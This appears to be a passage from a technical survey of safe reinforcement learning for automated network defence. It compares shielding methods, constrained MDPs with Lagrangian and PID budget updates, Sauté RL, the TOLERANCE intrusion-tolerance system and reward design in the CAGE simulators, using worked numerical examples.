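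Building a shield on worst-case assumptions about the situations that did not occur keeps the guarantee, but in Heck and colleagues' tests such a shield permitted the same actions as a strict one. A shield built on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a much weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues also built shields step by step from records of past decisions. These kept the guarantee and permitted far more actions, but could require very large records.

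### A risk allowance carried from state to state

Another way out is to make the agent say in advance where it will take its risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit p. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns an allowance q(s′) to each state s′ that could follow, subject to two conditions:

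Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′) ≤ q  and  q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

Here β(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′, or a slight overestimate of it. The first condition keeps the average of the new allowances within the current one. The second ensures that the agent can stay within whichever new allowance it receives.

Suppose an agent with a 10% allowance for failure is considering delaying a reimage. After a delay, the network stays quiet with probability 80%, and an intrusion spreads with probability 20%. Once it spreads, even the best response fails 30% of the time, so the agent must reserve at least 30% for that state. This uses 0.2 × 30 = 6 of its 10 percentage points. The other 4 points give the quiet state an allowance of 4 / 0.8 = 5%. If the intrusion spread with probability 40%, the reserve would take 12 points, more than the 10 available, so the shield would not let the agent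 always delay. The agent could still delay some of the time, because the shield limits the probabilities of actions and not just single actions.

In Heck and colleagues' example, the agent has 50% to divide between two situations. It can assign 100% to either one and nothing to the other, but it must choose before chance determines which situation occurs.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way stays within the limit p both during and after training, and that the shield does not exclude the best safe policy. They tested it on small grid worlds, a data-buffer task and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout. Agents trained with two standard methods that handle constraints through the training objective also learned to stay within it, but earned less reward. The shield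 slowed learning, most noticeably where the shortest route was too dangerous to use.

The proof requires the transition probabilities that affect safety to be known in advance, though the rewards can be unknown. Even then, "safe during training" means that the probability of a violation in each episode is limited. With a limit of 1%, an agent could cause about 100 violations in 10,000 training episodes without breaking the guarantee. The limit also covers the whole future, so if a network has an unavoidable 0.01% risk of a violation every day, a violation is almost certain eventually and no policy can meet any limit below 100%. An operator would have to apply the limit to a fixed period, such as a month.

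*SC2*, a KR 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends the method to rules about the probability of future events. In its main example, the system must, with probability at least 90%, always remain in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of never becoming unsafe. The 60% threshold can mark the point where a person should take over. This rule is stricter than a plain 10% limit on violations because entering a state below the threshold counts as a violation, even if the system never becomes unsafe.

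SC2 also guarantees safety during training, again for a known model. The results given for the four tests, which included Pac-Man, are only rewards, so the proof is the only evidence of safety. For a network, the 60% figure would be hard to calculate because it depends on how well the defence works against future attacks.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

An operator could estimate the probabilities by trying each action many times. If 100 test reimages all succeed, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is zero, and a shield computed from it would treat reimaging as certain to work. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead compute a range for each probability, and then a shield that works for the worst values in the ranges.

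For 100 successes in 100 trials, their formula gives a failure rate between 0 and 3.6%, with 95% confidence. But a shield relies on many probabilities, and all of their ranges have to be right. To be 95% confident about 1,000 ranges together, each one needs a confidence of 99.995%. At that level, the same 100 successes give a failure rate between 0 and 10%.

If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the guarantee holds during both training and use. The experiments compared this robust shield with one computed from single estimates of the probabilities, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shield met the required safety level wherever it could be computed, and earned more reward as the number of samples increased. The other shield often missed the required level with small or moderate numbers of samples. Each measurement covered only 15 episodes,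 too few to confirm a low violation rate without the proof.

With too few samples, the ranges are so wide that no shield can meet the limit, as happened in one version of Pac-Man. Samples also cannot prove that an event never happens, so the operator has to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible one has at least some minimum probability.

The method needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, and the agent has no shield during sampling. The experiments took the samples from a simulator, so the ranges describe the simulator. If its code has the wrong failure rate for a reimage, 20,000 simulated reimages will not correct it.

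### ProSh: a budget and a learned cost critic

*ProSh* uses no model at all. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, work with a constrained MDP, in which expected costs must stay below stated limits. Their shield relies on a cost critic, a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s if the agent then keeps costs as low as possible. The agent carries a remaining budget x, much like the risk allowance above. Each step works as follows:

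1. The agent proposes a probability for each action and a share of the budget to go with it.
2. The shield raises any share that is below the critic's prediction for that action.
3. If the average share is more than x, the shield moves probability to the action with the lowest predicted cost until the average fits.
4. If even that action's predicted cost is more than x, the agent takes it anyway, with all of the remaining budget.
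5. The agent's next budget is the share attached to the action it took, adjusted for the change in predicted cost.

Suppose the payroll database has 10 minutes of permitted downtime left. The critic predicts that removing a process will lead to 6 minutes of downtime and reimaging the server to 14. The agent wants to reimage with probability 80%. Leaving out discounting, the average is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 12.4 minutes, which is too much. The shield therefore replaces the agent's choice with removal in a fraction of cases

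λ = (12.4 − 10) / (12.4 − 6) = 0.375

This lowers the probability of reimaging to 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The average is now 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10 minutes, which equals the budget.

But if the agent does reimage the server, the downtime is 14 minutes, 4 more than were left. The shield does not correct this later, because the reimage was allotted 14 minutes and the agent continues with that figure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues intend this. They give a similar example in which the best policy takes a costly action half the time, and they criticise methods that forbid it. This makes sense for a limit on average cost, but under a service-level objective that applies to every month, an operator in this position would miss the target half the time.

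How far the average can exceed the budget depends on the critic. If Δ is its largest error for any action in any state, then

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget, which must be large enough to cover the lowest predicted cost, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, allows 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20 minutes of overspending. A 10-minute budget could therefore turn into 30 minutes on average. To keep the possible overspending to one minute, the critic would have to be accurate to 0.3 seconds everywhere, including in states the agent has hardly ever visited. The bound also applies to discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a minute of downtime 100 steps from now counts as only 22 seconds, but users lose the full minute.

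The bound holds during training, but it is of little use early on, when the critic has not seen much data and Δ may be large. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest using a larger safety margin in this phase as future work. They tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two navigation tasks, average cost was below the limit but some runs went over. The only method that was consistently safe on those two tasks earned almost no reward. The proof that ProSh can find the best policy covers only environments without randomness, so it does not apply to a network with random alerts.

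### Soft shields

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also use a learned cost critic, but their shield only lowers the probability of actions predicted to exceed the budget. The agent adapts to a new task without further training by taking its recent experience as input. For each action, the shield computes a margin, which is the remaining budget minus the predicted future cost. To be cautious, it uses the highest prediction from several critics. If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the action's probability by e to the power of the margin, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

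In the payroll example, the margin for reimaging is 10 − 14 = −4 minutes, so the multiplier is e⁻⁴, about 0.018. If the agent originally gave both actions equal probability, the chance of a reimage drops to 1.8%. If it originally gave reimaging a probability of 99%, the chance is still 64%. If costs are measured in hours, the same 4-minute excess gives a multiplier of 0.94, which changes the probabilities very little.

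Kwon and colleagues chose the soft version because critics make mistakes, and they describe the margin as a risk signal, not a certificate. Their theorem bounds how much the margin can shrink in one step, given the errors of the critic and the learned model that predicts the next state, but it does not guarantee the agent stays safe over a whole episode. The shield operates only after training, so it does not prevent violations while the agent and the critics are learning.

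The soft shield was tested on five simulated tasks, each with conditions the agent had not met in training. After a few episodes, the shield increased reward in four tasks compared with the same method without it, and average cost was no higher in any of the five. In one navigation task, average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.90 while cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. In the fifth task, cost fell by 81% but reward fell by 39%. In two tasks, the shield initially increased costs, which would matter on a live network. Violations occurred mainly when the budget was close to zero. A ban on unapproved firewall changes sets a budget of zero, so a soft shield is a poor fit for it.

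### When the defender cannot see the state

All these shields need to know the current state, which a network defender can only infer from alerts. One solution is to keep a list of all the states the network could be in. After each step, the shield adds every state that could have followed and removes those that do not fit the new observation. It then permits only actions that are safe in every state on the list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields for hidden states with modern learning algorithms. These shields need a partial model that covers the possible transitions and observations, but not their exact probabilities.

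After the third move of the five-host game, with the attacker undetected in the database, the only safe actions were to isolate the database or the backup. A defender without an alert cannot tell this position from one where the database is clean, so the shield has to take one of those servers offline whether or not anyone has attacked it. It would do so even if the chance of an intrusion were one in a million, because its list of possible positions does not include their probabilities.

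More alerts help the shield only if the absence of an alert is informative. In CAGE Challenge 4, most quiet scans raise no alert, so the absence of an alert does not rule out a scan, and the shield cannot use it to remove any state from its list of possible states. If the model wrongly assumed that every scan raised an alert, the shield would remove the true state from the list the first time a scan raised no alert, and from then on it could permit actions that let the attacker win.

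The lists also require a lot of computation. If each of five hosts may be clean or secretly compromised, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states and more than four billion possible lists of those states.

Carr and colleagues found that a well-integrated shield kept agents safe and could help them learn faster and perform better in tasks with rare rewards. Agents trained with the shield also remained safe after it was switched off, though this was an experimental result for those tasks and might not hold if the environment changes.

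### Actions that take time

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) describes timed shields, which add clocks to the model so that a rule can state how long something may last. For example, a rule might require a light to stay on for between one and five time units. A timed pre-shield lists the permitted actions, including waiting, and removes waiting when time runs out. A timed post-shield lets the system act until it makes a mistake or any further delay would break the rule, and then acts in its place. On a network, such a shield could lift a temporary firewall block after 30 minutes if the agent had not done so.

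Bloem and colleagues tested a post-shield on a simulated line of cars that had to keep a safe distance. Without the shield, learned controllers crashed in 703 of 1,000 runs with two cars and in 983 with ten, but in none with six. With it, they never crashed, whatever the number of cars. Controllers that trained without the shield and used it only afterwards scored higher than those that had it throughout, for example 915 points against 603 with two cars. This differs from the tests in which shields sped up learning, and Bloem and colleagues say it needs more study. For a network, training without a shield would be acceptable only in a simulator.

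After correcting a system, the shield should hand control back to it, but the shield cannot observe the system's internal state. Bloem and colleagues guarantee a handover only if the system makes a single temporary error of a type the designer has listed. For some systems no such shield exists, and covering every error of a given type can make the computation grow exponentially.

Delays also enlarge the model. In the five-host game, a reimage that takes five steps would add five conditions per host, one for each step remaining. Each host would then have ten conditions instead of five, and the number of positions would rise from 150,000 to 4.8 million.

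### A missed alert and a slow reimage

Hidden states and delays are worse together. The fastest attack in CAGE Challenge 4 takes four steps. The table shows when a response would finish if it started at the first alert.

| First alert | Remove finishes | Reimage finishes | Service disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the intruder arrives (step 0) | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 4 |
| When the intruder gains administrator rights (step 2) | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 4 |

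If the alert is immediate and monitoring has flagged the right process, removing that process takes one step less than the attack. If the defender misses the first alert, removal and reimaging both finish too late. A shield that models a reimage as a single move would still classify it as safe at step 2, because in its model the machine would be clean by step 3.

A timed shield would account for the need to start a reimage before the intruder arrives. But the defender cannot see whether an intruder is about to arrive, so a strict shield would have to reimage healthy machines repeatedly, which also takes the service down.

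A limit on the probability of a successful attack is more realistic, but missed alerts set a minimum for that probability. Suppose 10% of intruders go unnoticed for the first two steps, and every intruder attacks as fast as possible. If five intruders reach the server during an episode, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41%, even if the agent responds to every alert at once. No shield can bring this below a 10% limit by choosing between removal and reimaging after an alert. The agent would have to keep intruders from reaching the server, for example by blocking the server's zone in advance, which cuts off staff even when nobody attacks.

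## Budget limits and availability constraints

Unlike a shield, a budget lets the agent decide which disruptive actions are worth taking. An agent allowed 50 reimages can use them all during one attack or spread them over the episode. Training the agent requires a cost for each action, but not a list of forbidden situations or a model of everything an attacker might do. However, even the average cost is harder to control in practice than in theory.

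### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs alongside the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With one cost, the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ B

where G is the total reward, C the total cost and B the budget. Most definitions also discount later costs, which the examples below leave out.

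Suppose a defender has only two strategies, and the budget is 50 reimages per episode.

| Strategy | Damage from attacks | Reimages |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 20 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 80 |

Only the cautious strategy fits the budget by itself. A defender who tosses a coin before each episode to choose a strategy averages 50 reimages and 20 points of damage, the best result the budget allows, but half of all episodes then use 80 reimages. Altman showed that in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step, though the rule may have to be random.

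If the model is known and not too large, linear programming can find the best policy. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies. A company network has far too many states for this, so most researchers replace the limit with a penalty on cost, which they subtract from the reward.

### A price on disruption

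The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is zero or more. It combines reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[C] − B)

For a fixed λ, the term λB is the same for every policy. The agent therefore faces an ordinary learning problem in which it earns r − λc at each step instead of r.

In the example, the cautious strategy is worth −30 − 20λ and the aggressive one −10 − 80λ. The agent always prefers the aggressive strategy, and makes 80 reimages, when λ is below 1/3, and always prefers the cautious one, and makes 20, when λ is above 1/3. When λ is exactly 1/3, the two strategies are worth the same, so the coin toss is also optimal, but it is no better than either of them.

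For any λ, the maximum of L is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. Here the lowest bound is −20, at λ = 1/3, which equals the reward from the coin toss. If the defender could not randomise, the best reward within the budget would be −30, which is 10 points below the bound.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero whenever three conditions hold: rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the search covers all possible policies. Their proof generalises the coin toss. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and cost are weighted averages too.

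A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and the right mixture may not be among them. Paternain and colleagues extend the result to networks that can approximate every policy to within an error ε in each state. The resulting error in how often the policy visits each state and action can reach ε/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1. Their argument also requires the best policy for each penalty weight, but training often settles on one that is only better than similar policies. The argument also covers only policies that depend on the true state, which a network defender cannot see.

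A ban on unapproved firewall changes amounts to a budget of zero. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can stay strictly below that budget, and Slater's condition fails. For a rule like this, it is simpler to remove the forbidden action from the agent's options.

### One update of the price

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the training program adjusts it after each batch of episodes:

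λ ← max(0, λ + α(C̄ − B))

Here C̄ is the mean cost of the batch and α is a step size. Suppose the mean cost is 355, the budget is 50 and α is 0.01. The price rises by

0.01 × (355 − 50) = 3.05

If the penalty started at zero, the agent now loses 3.05 points for each reimage. If it also loses 10 points for each successful attack, a reimage is worthwhile only when it has at least a 30.5% chance of preventing one.

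The Lagrange multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. Since the mean cost is never below zero, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 per update, so undoing this one rise takes at least seven updates. If the policy needs three updates to react, the multiplier reaches 9.15. The agent may then stop reimaging altogether, leaving intruders in place for the 19 updates the multiplier takes to return to zero.

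Oscillation can also occur without slow reactions. If the agent always responds perfectly to the current penalty, the two strategies above, with the same step size, produce the following sequence.

| Update | Price before | Strategy chosen | Reimages | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Aggressive | 80 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Aggressive | 80 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Cautious | 20 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Aggressive | 80 | 0.6 |

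From the second update on, the strategies alternate indefinitely. The long-run average over training is 50 reimages, equal to the budget, but an operator who stops training and deploys the latest policy will have one that makes either 80 or 20. A training curve that averages to the budget is therefore weak evidence that the deployed policy stays within it, and the deployed policy needs its own test.

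Setting the multiplier λ to its optimal value for the latest costs makes the jumps larger. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the optimal λ is zero whenever costs are below the budget and the highest permitted value whenever they are above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a bang-bang response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the linear function with one whose optimum can lie between these extremes, and find that optimum by a short numerical search. Their method met the budget for mean cost in all six test settings.

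Some researchers learn a separate penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier) for each state, which makes oscillation worse. One reason, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a neural network that sets high weights near a hazard may also penalise safe states nearby. On a company network, that could mean a high weight on reimaging a test server because the server resembles the payroll database.

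### Steadier updates

*Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Achiam and colleagues (2017), solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty on cost. The algorithm predicts how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost, limits how far the policy may move, and picks the best change whose predicted cost is within the budget. If the current policy is already over the budget, the algorithm reduces cost first, without waiting for a penalty to build up. The predictions are accurate only for small changes and depend on estimates from a limited number of episodes, so costs can still exceed the budget during training.

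Each of these updates is also more complicated to compute. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the price method as a fairly small change to the code of a standard algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which helps explain the method's popularity.

In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel kept the Lagrange multiplier but adjusted it with a better method from control engineering. The ordinary update is an integral controller because the multiplier is a running total of past excesses over the budget. A PID controller adds a proportional term for the current excess and a derivative term for the change in the constrained quantity since the last update.

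Suppose the integral weight is 0.01 and the proportional weight is 0.02. At a mean cost of 355, the integral term is 3.05 and the proportional term is 6.10, so the Lagrange multiplier is 9.15. If the cost then drops to 45, the terms become 3.00 and −0.10, and the multiplier falls to 2.90. With the integral term alone, it would have fallen only from 3.05 to 3.00. The derivative term can act before a breach. If costs climb from 20 to 45, still within the budget, a derivative weight of 0.02 adds 0.5 to the multiplier.

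A large Lagrange multiplier, λ, can also destabilise training by making penalties much larger than rewards. *CSPO* (2026) explains that the PID method divides the objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 3.05, this gives reward a weight of 0.25 and cost a weight of 0.75. The method reduces oscillation and overshoot, but it adds weights that need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general controller that also estimates and corrects for disturbances, with the PID and ordinary updates as special cases. The paper tests it only in simulation.

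### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A better controller for the price still controls an average. *Sauté RL*, by Sootla and colleagues (2022), aims at a limit that holds in each episode. It adds the remaining budget z to the state, starting at B and falling by the cost of each action:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

The agent can then behave differently with 40 reimages left than with two. The method also replaces the usual reward with −n at every step once z is negative, where n is a large number. As n grows, even a small chance of exceeding the budget outweighs any reward the agent could gain by doing so, so the best policy stays within the budget in every episode if any policy can. ProSh also tracks a remaining budget, but lets individual episodes exceed it.

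The theory uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, but training needs a finite one, −n. If n is 10 and an attack reduces the reward by 15 points per step, the agent can improve its score by overspending on purpose. Once it has overspent, every action earns the same −n, so it has no reason to limit the excess. If the budget is a number of reimages, blocking reimaging when it runs out solves both problems. This does not work for a downtime budget, because a reimage that starts with ten minutes left may take fifteen.

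The agent also has more to learn. With a budget of 50 reimages, each situation on the network comes in 51 versions, one for each number of reimages left, and the best action may differ between them. Early in training, an agent that reimages at a rate of 355 times per 500 steps uses up its budget by about step 70. It then receives −n for the other 430 steps whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing about the later part of an episode.

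A limit on each episode can also make the best achievable result worse. If the two strategies above are the only ones available, the limit rules out the coin toss, and damage rises from 20 to 30.

### TOLERANCE: replicas in place of downtime

All of these methods limit reimages because each reimage takes a service down. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes a system, TOLERANCE, that runs several copies of the service on separate machines, called nodes, so that reimaging one is less likely to take the service down. TOLERANCE decides when to recover each node and how many nodes to run.

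The number of nodes N has to satisfy

N ≥ 2f + 1 + k

where f is the number of nodes that may be compromised or crashed at once, and k is the number that may be recovering. A client accepts an answer only if f + 1 nodes return it identically with valid signatures, so f compromised nodes cannot get a false answer accepted. With f nodes faulty and k recovering, at least f + 1 healthy ones still remain to answer. For the payroll database, tolerating one intrusion while another node recovers takes four servers.

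Hammar and Stadler prove that the service stays correct as long as this condition and several others hold. Correct here means that every request is eventually executed, every executed request came from a client, and all healthy nodes execute the same requests in the same order.

### When to recover a node

A node is healthy, compromised or crashed, and its controller cannot directly observe whether an intruder is present. Every minute the controller counts intrusion alerts, weighted by priority, and uses the count to update its belief b, the probability that the node is compromised.

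Suppose the belief is 10% and the alert count is four times as likely on a compromised node as on a healthy one. Leaving out crashes, the belief rises to

(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Under the published settings, if the controller waits another minute, a healthy node has a 10% chance of being compromised, and a compromised node has a 2% chance of a software update removing the intruder. The controller's belief that the node is compromised rises to 37% before any new alert arrives, and a second alert count like the first raises it to 70%.

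The controller minimises an average cost, to which each recovery adds 1 and each minute of leaving an intruder in place adds η, set to 2 in the experiments. If b is the probability that an intruder is present, waiting adds an expected 2b over the next minute and recovery adds 1, so recovery is better over that minute once b exceeds 50%. Recovery also lowers the risk in later minutes, so the best threshold is 50% or less, and the controller in the example would recover the node at 70%.

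The first theorem shows that it is optimal to recover the node when the belief reaches a threshold and to wait otherwise. If operators also require a recovery at fixed intervals, the threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, because an intruder has less time left.

The theorem assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler cite studies that support this for many types of intrusion but accept that it may not always hold. An intruder who triggers very few alerts could violate the assumption, in which case a threshold rule might still work well without being optimal. The other conditions are mostly technical, such as small but nonzero probabilities of attacks and crashes.

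Knowing the form of the best rule makes it much easier to find. In a test with recoveries at least every five minutes, a search over thresholds took about one minute and matched the cost of an exact method, 0.12. PPO took 28 minutes and ended with a higher cost, 0.18. Reinforcement learning was therefore one of the weaker options for a problem with such a simple structure.

### How many nodes to run

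A second controller decides whether to add a node. It minimises the average number of nodes while keeping average availability at or above a chosen limit, so its decision problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Availability here means the share of time in which at most f nodes are compromised or crashed.

In the second theorem, as with the coin toss, some optimal strategy randomly mixes two simpler ones. Each adds a node when the number of healthy nodes falls to a threshold, and the two thresholds correspond to different penalties for unavailability. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the availability limit is achievable and that having more healthy nodes now makes it more likely to have more later. Linear programming finds the best strategy even where those structural assumptions fail, and took less than two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 nodes.

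The availability limit applies to a long-run average, not to each month. The experiments set it at 90%, which allows an average of 72 hours of downtime per 30 days, compared with 43 minutes under a 99.9% target.

### Results on a testbed

Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on 13 physical servers with real software and ten types of intrusion, a setup closer to a working network than CybORG. They ran each strategy with 20 random seeds. The table shows results for systems that started with three nodes. The adaptive baseline recovers nodes on a schedule and adds a node when alerts reach twice their expected level.

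| Strategy | Availability | Minutes until recovery starts | Share of time with a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Scheduled, every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Scheduled, every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| Adaptive, every 15 minutes | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Adaptive, every 25 minutes | 94% | 6.6 | 3% |
| No recovery | 8% | 1,000 | 0% |

TOLERANCE's clearest gain is in speed. It starts a recovery about four times sooner than the 15-minute schedule because it responds to alerts. Its gain in availability is smaller and comes partly from recovering nodes more often. With nine nodes at the start, it reached 100% availability, compared with 99% and 100% for the 15-minute schedules. A comparison with five-minute schedules is fairer, and TOLERANCE responded faster than these while recovering nodes less often.

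The results do not show whether the system could meet a strict availability target. The margin of error is one percentage point, too wide to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Measured availability was also far above the 90% limit, so the test provides little evidence of how closely the controller can keep to a limit that is hard to meet.

The availability figure also leaves out the harm that recoveries do, since a recovering node counts as neither compromised nor crashed. The formula allows for k simultaneous recoveries, but the optimisation relies on the software to enforce this limit. With three nodes and f = 1, the formula allows no recoveries until the controller adds a fourth node. An organisation with an uptime target would need to measure whether clients received answers.

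### What the guarantee assumes

The second controller's model treats compromises and crashes as independent across nodes. Suppose each of four nodes is compromised 5% of the time and the service tolerates one compromised node. If intrusions are independent, two or more nodes are compromised 1.4% of the time, or about 10 hours in 30 days. If all four share a flaw and are always compromised together, this rises to 5%, or 36 hours. Hammar and Stadler justify the independence assumption by placing nodes in different locations and running different software on them. On their testbed, however, three of the ten software configurations had a weak SSH password, so an attacker could use the same method against all three.

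The proof assumes that the alert system and node controllers run in a protected part of each machine that an intruder cannot reach. This is a demanding assumption, because an intruder who did reach it could report a low belief and never trigger a recovery. The proof also requires unforgeable signatures, reliable authenticated connections and a network whose delays eventually stay within a limit. The controller that adds nodes must not fail. Each recovery must finish within one time step, which is realistic for replacing a software container but not for the five-step reimage of CAGE Challenge 4.

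An attacker can also exploit the threshold by triggering many false alerts, which cause unnecessary recoveries. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge this weakness, and Hammar's thesis later remodels the problem as a game against an attacker. Correct service also does not include secrecy. If a payroll database has four copies, an intruder can steal the data from any of them, and protections against this are left to future work.

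### When defending costs more than it saves

TOLERANCE constrains availability directly but still relies on a chosen weight, η, to decide when a recovery is worthwhile. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, shows how sensitive such decisions can be. A journal rejected the manuscript in 2010 as too simple to be of practical use, and Kreidl describes it as essentially unreviewed, but its formulas still help show the trade-off.

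The system is normal, under attack or failed, and the defender always knows which. During an attack, the defender can wait, take a defensive action or reset the system. After a failure, the defender always resets. Suppose that at each step, a normal system has a 20% chance of being attacked, and an attack that isn't stopped has a 20% chance of causing a failure. A defensive action stops the attack half the time, and a reset always works. Each step under attack has a cost of 1, and each reset has a cost of 10.

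| Response to an attack | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| Wait for a failure, then reset | 1.36 |
| Defend, if each defensive action costs 1 | 0.61 |
| Defend, if each defensive action costs 5 | 1.59 |
| Reset at once | 1.67 |

Defending extends the average time to a failure from 11 steps to 41. But if a defensive action costs more than about 4.1, waiting has a lower total cost, because every attempt adds to the total and many attempts fail. Raising the estimated cost from 4 to 4.2 therefore changes the best policy from defending against every attack to defending against none. With a budget, the operator doesn't have to choose this cost by hand, but the training program has to find an equivalent one.

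The reliability of a reset can matter more than its cost. If attacks are rare but fast, with a 1% chance of starting and a 50% chance per step of causing a failure, resetting immediately is better than waiting whenever resets after a failure work less than 98% of the time. This holds for any costs that meet the model's assumption that a failure costs at least as much per step as a reset. This problem does not arise in TOLERANCE, whose model has no failed recoveries, only new intrusions.

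The defender's effort can also have a budget. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) treat unpatched software flaws as a queue and limit the rate at which the defender can patch them. They also penalise changes to that rate in proportion to their size, to discourage abrupt reorganisations. In a test based on records of real flaws in open-source software, the learned policy reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90% compared with existing practice, with the same overall maintenance budget.

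### Can a better reward replace a budget?

Penalties and budgets may be unnecessary if a simpler reward already leads to restrained behaviour. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense rewards, which score many events and actions at every step, with sparse ones, which score only one or two outcomes. They trained 25 agents for each reward and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

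One of their simulators was MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge with 13 machines. Its default reward is dense and subtracts one point for each Restore. The main sparse reward has no action penalties and gives one point for each step in which no host is compromised and the attacker is confined to the user zone.

| Reward | Compromised hosts | Restores on user machines | Restores on other hosts | Attacks that disrupted the key server |
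|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, +1 for a secure network | 1.29 | 62.9 | 3.4 | 0.28 |
| Sparse, as above, and −1 if the key server is disrupted | 1.35 | 62.9 | 12.3 | 2.56 |
| Sparse, only −1 if the key server is disrupted | 2.77 | 6.7 | 21.9 | 4.93 |
| Default dense reward | 1.41 | 16.3 | 69.3 | 0.03 |

The first column is an average per step, and the others are averages per episode. For each step, the first column counts the compromised hosts either during the step or at its end, whichever number is larger, because a defender who acts last can otherwise hide a brief intrusion.

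A badly chosen penalty can increase the use of the action it is meant to discourage. Agents restored machines 86 times per episode under the default reward, which penalises restoring, and 66 times under the first sparse reward, which has no such penalty. Bates and colleagues suggest that the default's penalties conflict. An intruder on a user machine loses the agent only 0.1 points per step, so restoring that machine is worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise stay for more than ten steps. Agents therefore leave intruders on user machines. The intruders then spread to more important hosts, which the agents restore repeatedly.

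The sparse reward also moved most restores away from the servers, which is valuable if server downtime matters most. But attackers disrupted the key server about nine times as often as under the default, and the worst 5% of cases averaged 3.1 compromised hosts rather than 2.0. An organisation that depends on that one server might reasonably prefer the default.

Agents that make 66 restores in 100 steps are not restrained by an uptime standard. Silva's limit for CAGE Challenge 4 is 50 restores per 500 steps, which would allow ten in 100 steps. The comparison is rough because the simulators differ, but the agents were far above any such limit.

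The number of restores also depended on whether the attacker or the defender moved first in each step, which a defender cannot control. Bates and colleagues varied this order in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. The table gives the average number of restores in 100 steps for agents that could also place decoys.

| Who moves first | Sparse, +1 for a secure network | Dense, with penalties for actions |
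|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 100 | 81 |
| Defender | 0.6 | 41 |
| Random | 59 | 81 |

When the attacker moved first, the agent with no penalty for restoring machines restored one at every step, because this maximised its reward. When the defender moved first, decoys were enough and the agent rarely restored anything. The low count in the second case was a side effect of the move order, since the reward was the same in both.

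Bates and colleagues make a good case for simpler rewards, at least in simulators where each episode starts with a secure or nearly secure network. They do not claim that sparse rewards are always better, and their agents had no budget limit. A budget can be added to a sparse reward as easily as to a dense one. The reward would cover security, and disruption would be counted separately against the budget. An agent that restored a machine at every step would then exceed its budget, and the penalty for each restore would rise until the agent found another way to defend the network or gave up some security.

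## Conditional value at risk as an objective and a constraint

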